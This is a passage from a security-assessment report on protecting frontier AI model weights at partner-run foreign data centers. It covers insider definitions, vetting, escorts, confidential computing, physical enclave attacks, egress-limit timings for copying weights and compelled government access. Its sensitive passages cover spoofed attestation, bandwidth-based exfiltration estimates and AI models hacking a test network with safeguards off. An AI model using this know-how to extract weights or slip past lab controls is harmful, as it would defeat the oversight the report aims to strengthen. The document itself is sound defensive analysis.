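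The lab's own suppliers need checking too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip in April 2026, after this access had been possible for several weeks.

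### The example site's list

The headcounts below are invented, like the site itself.

| Group | Employer | People | Of whom in the host state | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Partner's security contractor | 120 | 120 | Doors, cameras, visitor passes |
| Power and cooling engineers | Partner | 90 | 90 | Building |
| Cleaners, couriers, builders | Partner's subcontractors | 150 | 150 | Building |
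| Partner's executives and site managers | Partner | 10 | 10 | Can direct the three groups above |
| Hardware technicians | Staffing agency hired by the operator | 80 | 80 | Servers and chips, by hand |
| System administrators | Operator | 60 | 20 | Software on the machines |
| Network engineers | Operator | 30 | 10 | Connections inside and out |
| Firmware engineers | Operator | 40 | 0 | Low-level software, remotely |
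| Operator's executives and managers | Operator | 15 | 5 | Can approve access for themselves and others |
| Visiting repair engineers | Chip and server makers | 25 | 15 | Servers and chips, on request |
| Firmware developers | Chip and server makers | 35 | 0 | Updates the site installs |
| Model-serving staff | Lab | 25 | 0 | Weights and serving software |
| **Total** | | **680** | **500** | |

Only 25 of the 680 people work for the lab. The partner and its contractors employ 370, most of whom can enter the building but have no login. Another 225 work for the operator or its staffing agency, and 60 work for the hardware makers.

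The table leaves out 20 host-state officials who can instruct the partner's executives. They have no badge or account, so they would not appear in the site's records. The lab would have to identify them from ownership papers and local law.

### What Anthropic meant by an insider

In a footnote to the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic sorted insiders by their access. It promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who had neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. The promise did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so even a newly hired administrator would be a sophisticated insider if they had standing access to a serving machine.

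The footnote also excluded insiders compromised by a state, whatever their access. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It did not specify whether someone had to work for Anthropic to be an insider.

### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

That omission led to a public argument in November 2025. Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the company whose machines run them. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reasoned as follows:

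1. Anthropic promised to protect ASL-3 weights against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Anthropic sells its models through many of those companies' cloud regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give such a team nearly unlimited physical access to the machines.
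4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected because he thought a company should keep its published promises as written, but he did not call Anthropic's choice reckless.

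Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, and that "cloud environments are no different". He wrote that the company had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant none of the providers could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed his concern.

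Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. He also read "insider" more broadly than Habryka. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which defines insiders by their authorized access to an organization's facilities, equipment, networks or information. Habryka and the people he consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors.

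Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people counted as sophisticated insiders under the broad reading, while readers like him had assumed 50 to 100. He did not show how he arrived at either figure. Karnofsky disputed the larger one, saying he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. He expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders with such access.

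### What each side established

Habryka established that the wording was unclear and, I think it is fair to conclude, that his reading fits it better.

Anthropic attached the insider footnote to the words "internal employees", and it justified the change by saying that few employees were capable of theft. However, Habryka did not establish that a theft would succeed. He inferred where the weights were stored from the regions where Anthropic's models were on sale, and he inferred that the machines were vulnerable from a paper in which Anthropic called for stronger hardware protections. He had not seen the controls Anthropic had agreed with its providers, so the "probably" in his title is needed.

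Clinton's reply doesn't settle whether Anthropic protects the weights from a cloud company's executives. If ASL-3 doesn't require protection against them, Anthropic can apply the standard at every data center without providing it.

Karnofsky's later replies are more useful to an assessor because he conceded that he had taken sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the policy referred to systems that process weights. He counted a partner's employees who have physical access to the machines, but no authorized access to the weights, among the attackers Anthropic protects against. His impression was that Anthropic met that standard, but he said that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details.

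The three readings give very different results at the example site. The table assumes that the lab has authorized five of the operator's administrators to handle the weights, and that building access alone does not count as access to the machines.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | People at the example site | Number excluded from the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff with access | Model-serving staff | 25 |
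| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | Model-serving staff, technicians, administrators, network and firmware engineers, operator's managers, visiting repair engineers | 275 |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights | Model-serving staff and five administrators | 30 |

On the second reading, 250 of the 275 excluded people work for companies other than the lab. This is the most literal reading of the footnote's words about access and the worst for anyone relying on the promise.

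Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic instead dropped the footnote in its 2026 rewrite, and repeated the exclusion in its February 2026 Risk Report without saying whose employees it covers. The industry recommendations in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refer to "malicious employees and other insiders". Anthropic evidently counts some people who are not employees as insiders, but these could just be contractors.

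Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret unclear parts of its safety policy, so an outsider cannot impose a different reading, even a better one. An assessor should ask that officer for a written answer on whether ASL-3 covers theft by a technician who works for the operator's staffing agency.

RAND avoids much of this difficulty because it designed SL3 to stop both disgruntled employees and industrial espionage organizations, so the level covers a partner's technician whether he counts as one or the other. Anthropic's promise covers one of those groups but excludes part of the other, which is why the definition matters so much for it.

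### When the partner answers to a state

The definition of "insider" matters less when the partner is linked to a state, because Anthropic's commitment also excludes targeted state programs and insiders whom a state has compromised. If a guard with no login counts as an insider, he is a basic one, and Anthropic promises to control that risk, but the promise no longer applies once the host state recruits him.

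At the example site, 500 of the 680 people work where the host state can approach them in person. The state might not need to recruit anyone secretly, because an instruction passed down through the partner's management could look like ordinary work to the guard or engineer who received it. A lab with the same exclusions would face this problem at Stargate UAE, where the country's national security adviser controls G42, the landlord.

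Anthropic had a reason for drawing the line there. Karnofsky wrote that his main concern was individual terrorists or small groups, and a state with its own weapons scientists gains less from a model that helps beginners. But a host state could want the weights for other purposes, such as building its own AI industry or running the model without the lab's restrictions. The argument also depends on how capable the models are, and Karnofsky limited his view to the AI of November 2025. In its S-1 amendment a year later, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research, though it based this on expected future models and its rate of progress, not on the models it already had.

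So an assessor at a state-linked site should treat ASL-3 as offering no assurance against the host state. Controls built to stop criminals also give the weights some protection against a state, but Anthropic has not promised that this protection will be enough.

### The limits of vetting

A lab might call for thorough background checks on everyone who can reach the machines, as the EU's code does for some contractors. The lab does not employ most of these people, but it can ask their employers to check them. Local law determines what the employers may ask and whether they may share the answers.

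Those laws vary widely. In the EU, a private company can process criminal-record data only where the law specifically authorizes it. In the United States, federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors and restricts hiring decisions based on national origin or citizenship. A contract that requires "vetting to the lab's own standard" could be routine in one host country and unlawful in another, so the lab needs local legal advice before relying on such a clause.

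The records may also be unreliable. A criminal-record certificate usually comes from the government of a country where the person has lived. If the host state wants to place someone at the site, it can issue that person a clean certificate. A host-state security clearance has the same weakness, because the service that grants it may be the one the lab is worried about.

Vetting also works poorly against compulsion. Vetters look for signs that someone might choose to steal, such as debts, past crimes or undisclosed contacts, but an honest employee with none of these can still receive an order from the police. Jeremy Daum, a China specialist at Yale Law School, told the news outlet ProPublica in 2025 that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from security forces. The pressure will differ in other countries, but an assessor should ask how hard it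 would be to resist such a request in every host state.

Hiring only home-state citizens is a limited safeguard, because they need the host state's permission to live and work there, and its police can detain them. Some Gulf states also set quotas for employing their own nationals.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, lists intensive vetting, isolated facilities, and restrictions on travel and communication among the measures that could be needed to protect research secrets from highly capable state attackers. It warns that some measures might require government support and years of preparation. A staffing agency abroad is unlikely to provide all of this for a lab.

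Moving the most sensitive jobs to offices in the home state is often better than investigating the local staff who hold them. The operator of the example site could do this with the jobs of its 20 local administrators and 10 local network engineers. The 80 technicians' jobs have to stay because they involve handling the machines, and someone has to supervise the technicians.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

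Supervision can fail even when the supervisors are loyal and have security clearances. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. The department required people handling its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this rule by having workers in the United States with security clearances, called "digital escorts", enter the engineers' commands for them.

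An engineer in China would take on a repair request, meet an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort copied into the government's system. One contractor had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these interactions a month. It had advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only "highly preferred".

Many escorts could not judge what they were entering. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognize a harmful script with a harmless name, but he thought such a script could do only limited damage and that the arrangement provided a recording and a witness.

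Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it also used internal reviews, automated code checks and other monitoring. Those safeguards may have worked. ProPublica did not find that any escorted engineer had attacked the government, but wrote that it was difficult to know whether any had. That uncertainty is a problem for an assessor, who cannot rely on a supervisor to show that no attack took place if the supervisor could not recognize one.

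Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort arrangement to the government, yet a 2025 security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention the company's operations in China or its foreign engineers. Former senior officials had never heard of the escorts. A lab that relies on an operator's security plan to identify who can reach its model could miss an entire group in the same way.

ProPublica reported that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter documenting a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department cloud systems. According to ProPublica, the department's new rules allow only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they are giving others access to. Logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted, with their countries of origin, and record the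 commands and changes they made.

A lab could copy the rules on qualifications and logs almost word for word. The rule on nationality is harder to transfer, because a host state can be a US partner and still be the party most likely to steal the model from a particular site.

Qualified escorts need not be very expensive at a single site. If technicians at the example site make 60 one-hour repair visits a day, the site needs 420 escort hours a week, or 11 full-time escorts on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and uneven shifts. The lab would need to employ the escorts itself or choose them jointly with the operator, because if the staffing agency supplied both the technicians and the escorts, the same manager could direct both.

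### What RAND recommends against insiders

RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats at all, though RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. This considerably weakens Google DeepMind's SL2 recommendation at a partner's site, where hundreds of people from outside the lab may have legitimate access.

Protection against insiders begins at SL3. RAND gives priority to reducing the number of people with authorized access to the weights. Those who remain should work through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions should need approval from more than one person. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. Other SL3 measures include:

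- a program for detecting and handling insider threats
- manual monitoring of sensitive actions, with automated alerts for unusual ones
- frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders, and routine searches for unauthorized devices
- tests in which an outside team plays the part of an insider
- suppliers with security to match the lab's own

RAND's SL4 adds heavier guarding, meticulous logs of all access, and a ban on personal or other devices near the machines that hold the weights.

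At the example site, however, the partner's guards would carry out the sweeps and keep the door records, so the people under suspicion would be collecting the evidence. The lab would need its own copy of the records and the right to send in its own search team without notice.

Within one company, requiring a second approver, as Anthropic does, forces a thief to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. At a partner's site, two approvers provide little more protection than one if both answer to the host state, so at least one should work for the lab and live outside that state.

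## Technical protections against the company that runs the machines

Vetting and escorts make it less likely that someone at a foreign site will try to copy the weights, and technical protections should make the attempt fail. Encryption works well while the weights are in transit or on a disk, but a chip needs them unencrypted to run the model. Computing directly on encrypted weights is not yet practical at the scale of frontier models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs.

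On ordinary hardware, the company supplying the servers can read anything in their memory, as the AI company Cohere explains to customers in its *Security Model*. Confidential computing hardware keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. The processor decrypts the data only inside an enclave, a sealed-off area closed even to the machine's operating system. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer versions in their clouds.

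The guide describes a design and is not evidence that Claude runs this way at any partner's site. An assessor should first ask whether the lab uses confidential computing at the site, and on which machines.

### From the lab to the site's disks

The lab encrypts the weights before sending them to the site, and it does not send the key with them. The operator can see the encrypted file's size and arrival time, and can copy or delete the file, but cannot read it. The lab's software can detect any change to the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore accept ordinary cloud storage for encrypted weights.

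A thief can keep an encrypted copy of a model until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption, perhaps with a quantum computer. The copy will lose commercial value as better models come out, but any help it could give with building a weapon will stay useful for longer. The lab also has to account for every unencrypted copy, because one overlooked backup would make the other protections pointless.

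### Attestation and the release of the key

To start the model, the operator's software launches an enclave containing a small loader program. The loader holds no secrets, so the lab and the operator can both inspect its code. The enclave then has to obtain the key:

1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and of the system software beneath it.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint and a new public key that the enclave has just created.
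3. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the lab approved.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

This check is remote attestation. A chip produces a signed report of the hardware and software it is running, and someone elsewhere verifies it.

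The operator carries all of these messages, so it can count, delay or block them. It could also launch an old loader with a known flaw, and the key server would accept it unless the lab had withdrawn approval for that version. The operator could also start the enclave in debugging mode, which lets an outsider watch the program run, so the server should refuse to release a key to an enclave in that mode.

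A matching fingerprint shows only that the enclave is running the expected program. If only the operator compiled that program, the lab may have approved one with a hidden way of leaking the weights. A reproducible build lets both companies compile the same source code and check that the results are identical. Attestation also doesn't show what is happening in the room, including who is standing next to the machine.

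### Who holds the key

Key custody is control of the encryption keys needed to read the stored weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the keys.

| Where the key is | What the operator could do | Drawback for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's key service, in the lab's account | Bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights | Easy to set up, but requires trusting the operator |
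| Lab's own server, elsewhere | Block or delay requests for the key | The lab must build a secure server and verify attestation correctly |
| Inside the enclave | Shut down the machine that holds the key | Difficult engineering, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Using the operator's key service at the example site would defeat the protection against the operator. It would also let a thief who took over the lab's administrator account grant himself access to the key by editing a policy.

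Keeping the key on a server that the lab runs in its home country is a sensible minimum. The lab can record every release of the key, and for a particularly risky model it can keep the server offline except when a machine is due to start. Where the key is kept also affects whom a government can order to hand it over.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key to stay inside the enclave. That removes the outside server as a target, but the key's security then depends entirely on hardware in the partner's building.

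### While the model runs, and when it is deleted

The AI chips are separate from the server's main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected memory and can receive encrypted data. Without that feature, the main processor has to send the weights to the AI chip unencrypted, which the guide calls "not airtight".

The guide does not cover the connections between AI chips. This is a serious gap for the example site, where one copy of the weights occupies at least seven chips. The lab would need separate evidence that nobody can read the weights on those connections.

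Even if all these protections work, the operator can see how busy the site is, slow it down, switch machines off or start more. In the simpler design, the operator's systems also decrypt each prompt before passing it to the enclave, so the operator could read users' conversations and alter the replies. Encrypting the conversation all the way from the user to the enclave prevents both.

An operator's assurances are more credible if an outsider has tested them. Amazon designed its Nitro system to give its own staff no access to customers' workloads, and it put that guarantee in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the claims. The review is useful evidence for an AWS region abroad, but it does not apply to a partner's own servers.

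To delete a model, the lab can destroy the key, which makes any encrypted copies on the operator's disks and backups unreadable. This works only if nobody else has the key, and a lab that uses the operator's key service has to trust the operator on that. The lab also has to make sure the enclaves stop running, because they still hold decrypted weights. It needs a separate plan for emergencies, when it may have lost contact with the site.

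### Cheap physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is designed to resist someone who controls a machine's software. In the fall of 2025, university researchers published three attacks that defeat it when the attacker also has physical access to the machine. The Belgian university KU Leuven said the hardware for its attack, Battering RAM, costs under 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, at between $50 and $1,000.

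Those two worked only on servers with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked against the latest protections from Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors. It also undermined Nvidia's protections, because the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips depends on the processor beside them, the trade outlet SecurityWeek reported. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could use stolen attestation keys to run an AI model with no protection while the lab received reports that everything was in order. The lab's key server would then hand over the key and log the release as normal.

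Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain outside what its product is meant to stop, and AMD took the same position. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post online by June 2026, adds that Intel cannot fix the weakness by updating the processor's internal code and that AMD plans no firmware update. These replies are consistent, since neither company ever promised to stop physical attacks. But a lab that tells customers its partner cannot read the weights is promising protection that the chipmakers have declined to offer.

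TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). This is an obstacle for a burglar but not for the operator of the example site, whose administrators control the operating system and whose hired technicians handle the servers. The state-linked partner has the building and owns the chips, so it would only need to recruit an administrator or hack in.

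A lab using these processors should therefore treat every opened server as a security incident until it has ruled one out. It could lock the racks, send the camera feeds to its own staff as well as the partner's, and have its escorts attend each repair. If a server goes offline without a scheduled repair, the lab should inspect it before the key server sends it the key again.

### What ASL-3 asks of a partner

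Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wants access to the model weights needs a second person's approval, a physical security key and a stated reason, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic's devices run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs.

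The same document contains Anthropic's answer to the clause on third-party environments that it later dropped. Partners had to implement "equivalent security controls", including:

- multi-factor logins and access based on a person's role
- code review by more than one person, and checks that nobody has tampered with the software
- separation of Anthropic's systems from those of other customers
- protections against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests
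- approval before anyone gains access to a model deployment

This is a reasonable list for a large cloud company, and the operator of the example site could probably satisfy it. It does not mention confidential computing, and it leaves out guards and repairs, as does Anthropic's later list of ten controls. The physical attacks Anthropic described were break-ins at offices and pressure on employees, which suggests Anthropic was not thinking mainly about data centers. It is unclear whether a landlord that owns the chips but runs no software would count as a partner. An assessor should ask for the list to apply to the landlord by name, with physical controls added.

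### Egress limits and the example site

An egress limit is a cap on how fast data can leave a secure network, meant to make copying the model weights slow and easier to detect. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version with ASL-3 and called it experimental. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out undetected.

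The weights at the example site take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A thief copying them over a 1 megabit per second connection would need about 185 days, long enough for even a slow investigation to catch the theft.

The example site cannot work at that speed. It serves 10 million tokens per second at about 4 bytes (32 bits) each, which comes to about 320 megabits per second. Web formatting and encryption add to this traffic, and the cap needs some room for busy periods, so the table assumes a cap of 400 megabits per second.

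| Speed available to the thief | Where it comes from | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | A strict cap on a site with little traffic | 185 days |
| 3.2 megabits per second | 1% of the example site's normal traffic | 58 days |
| 32 megabits per second | 10% of normal traffic | 5.8 days |
| 80 megabits per second | Spare room under the cap | 56 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | A moderate cap | 44 hours |
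| 320 megabits per second | All normal traffic | 14 hours |

A thief who used all the bandwidth that normally carries the site's traffic would cut off its users, and the lab would notice. Spare bandwidth is more worrying, because a thief could use it to copy the weights out over a weekend without delaying any replies. A thief willing to accept a less precise copy of the model could halve the file size and the transfer times.

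An egress limit protects a busy serving site much less than a storage vault or a training cluster. The lab could regain some of that protection by reserving the fast connection for replies and limiting all other traffic, including maintenance data and logs, to 1 megabit per second. To steal the weights quickly, a thief would then have to disguise them as replies.

The lab can catch that by comparing the number of tokens the model generated with the number of bytes that left the building. The count has to be accurate to well under 1%, or a slow theft will go undetected. The lab can also compare releases of the key with planned machine starts, and plant decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Anthropic already uses similar decoys.

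None of this helps if someone walks out with the weights on a drive, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. To prevent that, the lab needs door records, searches and an inventory of every drive. The lab also has to control the egress limit itself, because the operator's network engineers can raise any limit they configure. The limit may not matter if the landlord can run another cable out of the building.

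### Anthropic's roadmap as of October 2026

Anthropic lists its longer-term security projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026, candidate projects included a study of using confidential computing throughout model development, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*. In April, the company instead chose to prototype research under extreme security, including isolated networks, and to develop a way to prove which model produced an output.

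By 5 May, early discussions had made Anthropic skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements.

The update of 19 October is more hopeful. Anthropic had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and begun putting some of the necessary controls into its real systems. It also planned to deploy isolated inference systems "in the near future". This is partly consistent with the doubts of May, because serving a finished model needs far fewer outside connections than research does. But Anthropic wrote that it had not focused on the matching physical security. Physical security is the harder half of the problem at a partner's site, so the prototype is weak evidence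 that isolation would work there.

The other project, now called inference verification, checks that an output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic runs a prototype on its production systems and signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one harmless glitch. At a foreign site, verification could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model, but not that someone had stolen it, because a stolen copy can run elsewhere while the original keeps producing valid signatures.

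In October Anthropic also added goals for data center physical security and platform security to its list of improvements. It aims to complete a strong majority of the list by 1 July 2027. It said these areas matter more as it builds its own data centers and runs more machines without a cloud company's software underneath. That is a useful change from the office break-ins of 2025. But the explanation refers to Anthropic's own buildings, so a customer should ask whether the goals will also apply to a partner's.

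### What cheap AI hacking does to attacker ratings

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute has made RAND's resource figures for each class of attacker harder to use. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

The AI Security Institute built the network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps and did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the best result on an easier network with a planted route was from Claude Mythos Preview, which the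 institute found could complete it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login credentials. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do.

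A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run fits within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows an SL1 attacker, so a small budget is no longer good evidence of limited skill. An assessor who dismisses an attacker because he has little money and works alone is assuming that he cannot obtain a strong model that lacks safeguards. These runs do not prove that an amateur can now defeat SL3 defenses, since the institute did not rate Zero Energy on RAND's scale.

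That assumption is often right for now, because OpenAI restricts the most permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, but it may not stay right for long. In 2025, models with downloadable weights trailed the leading models in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute later found narrower gaps, though it warned that downloadable models might not match the latest jumps in capability. Someone who stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could use it to steal the next model without waiting for downloadable models to catch up.

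The extra starting access is a weaker objection at a partner's site than elsewhere, because many of the possible attackers there already work inside. The absence of defenders is a better reason for caution. State agencies also keep an advantage on the hardest targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

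An assessor should give more weight to where an attacker starts and who would notice him than to his budget. The lab could build a replica of the site's network and attack it with the strongest model available, with the usual security staff on duty. Twelve runs at $168 each would cost about $2,000 in model use. Hacking the network would not open an enclave by itself, but it could give an attacker the control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires.

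### Matching the protections to SL3, SL4 and SL5

The example site could plausibly reach SL3, the level for criminal groups and insiders, if the lab holds the keys, verifies attestation and runs its own egress limit. Confidential computing reduces the number of people the lab has to watch, but technicians would still need escorts during repairs, because an SL3 attacker can easily afford hardware that costs $1,000 or less.

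RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, at SL4, the security level that covers standard operations by state agencies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three assurances that RAND wants: protection against physical attack, a key created and kept inside the enclave, and audited, signed code. A lab can work on the key and the code itself, but it cannot get the physical protection from Intel or AMD processors that are vulnerable to TEE.fail, because both companies exclude physical attacks from the threats they protect against. The weights would still be exposed to the host state, though a lab might argue that suitable hardware is not yet available.

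| Level | Needed at the example site | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Lab-held keys, attestation, a lab-run egress limit with byte counts, escorts for every repair | Plausible if the lab controls all of these |
| SL4 | Key kept in the enclave, audited and signed code, hardware that resists physical attack | Not with the affected Intel and AMD processors |
| SL5 | The SL4 measures, plus experts searching for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights | Not realistic in a building the host state can control |

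## What governments can demand, and the lessons of past cloud disputes

Locks, escorts and encryption mostly guard against people who break the rules, but a government can change the rules. Under compelled access, a state legally orders a company to hand over data, keys or control of systems. An employee who complies is obeying the law of the country where they work.

No order to hand over a frontier model's weights has become public. The closest evidence comes from a decade of disputes over emails, phone backups and government files in the cloud. In most of those disputes, customers feared the cloud provider's own government, whereas a lab operating abroad has more to fear from the host state.

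### Four questions for any site

An assessor can test a site's exposure to compelled access with four questions:

1. Which states can give orders to the companies and people involved?
2. What can each state order them to do? Handing over a stored file is a much smaller demand than decrypting it, rewriting software or recording users.
3. Who holds the keys, and in which country? A company that cannot read the weights has little to hand over, though some states can order it to change that.
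4. May the company or person who receives the order tell the lab?

The answers can differ for the building, the operator, the staff and the lab's local subsidiary, so each needs its own.

In the simplest case, police with a warrant enter the data center and remove machines, which the host state can always do whether or not anyone cooperates. Orders to the operator can go further, because its administrators can log in, copy files and install software. If the operator is a foreign company, the state can enforce those orders through the company's local branch, license and property.

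Governments can give orders to individual staff. An employer's headquarters may want to fight an order in court, but an engineer facing arrest may not be able to wait for the result, and a secrecy rule might forbid him to tell his manager.

The lab's local subsidiary is easy to overlook because it has no role in running the site. It may be only a sales office, but it has directors, a bank account and perhaps logins to the lab's systems in its home country.

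### Orders from the provider's home state

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that the warrant did not reach Ireland, and won in a federal appeals court in 2016. An Irish subsidiary ran the data center, but Schwartz (2018) notes in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* that Microsoft staff in Washington State could also retrieve the emails, "without ever leaving their desks", as one of the appeals judges put it.

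Congress settled the question before the Supreme Court ruled. The CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March 2018, requires providers to disclose communications and customer records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are inside or outside the United States, as Bitkower and Orpett explain. The government then replaced its original warrant with a new one, SCOTUSblog reported. On 17 April, the Supreme Court declared the original dispute moot in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

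Storing the emails in Dublin therefore gave them no lasting protection. The CLOUD Act's reach depends on control, which, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out, the act does not define. This leaves room for argument at a partner-operated site, where one company may have the machines and another the keys. The argument matters little to the U.S. government when it comes to an American lab's weights, because it can give orders to the lab itself. It matters more for foreign users' conversations.

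A host state could use the same reasoning in reverse. If someone in the lab's local sales office can open a file stored at headquarters, the host state can order that person to open it. A lab should therefore make sure nobody in its local subsidiary can reach the weights, the keys or the systems that release them.

Europeans objected to the reach of American law well before the CLOUD Act. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had complained about Facebook's transfers of personal data from Ireland to the United States. On 16 July 2020, in Schrems II, the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, the agreement that allowed many such transfers. The judges found that American surveillance programs went further than EU law allows and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge them in court. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but they had to check whether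 the destination country's law would undermine the contract and, if so, add protections or stop.

That check is a good model for a lab, since a partner's promise offers little protection if local law can override it. The European data protection authorities later gave guidance on which added protections would work. They accepted encrypted storage when the keys stay in Europe or another trusted country. But they found no effective technical measure for a cloud company that needs to process unencrypted data in a country whose government has excessive powers to access it. A lab serving a model has a similar problem, which confidential computing only partly solves.

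### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's agreement. The French Senate's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route* records the answer as "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it). Carniaux was under oath, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

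Carniaux acknowledged the legal power but did not say that such a transfer had happened. The distinction came up again on 13 May 2026, when Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) testified before the French National Assembly. According to the transcript, *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said the company challenges demands in court and had never handed over data from a European public administration. She mentioned one case in three years involving a private company.

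The committee asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would be legally required to comply if its appeals failed. De Bilbao did not answer yes or no and offered a written reply. She said that Microsoft cannot supply data when the customer holds the encryption keys in its own vault as part of confidential computing. The AWS representative similarly argued that a provider can hand over only what it can technically access.

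An assessor can ask an operator whether it has ever handed over a customer's data, but a truthful "no" does not rule out a first order in the future. The assessor can also ask whether the operator would be able to hand over the data if a court ordered it to. That answer depends on the system's design, so engineers can check it.

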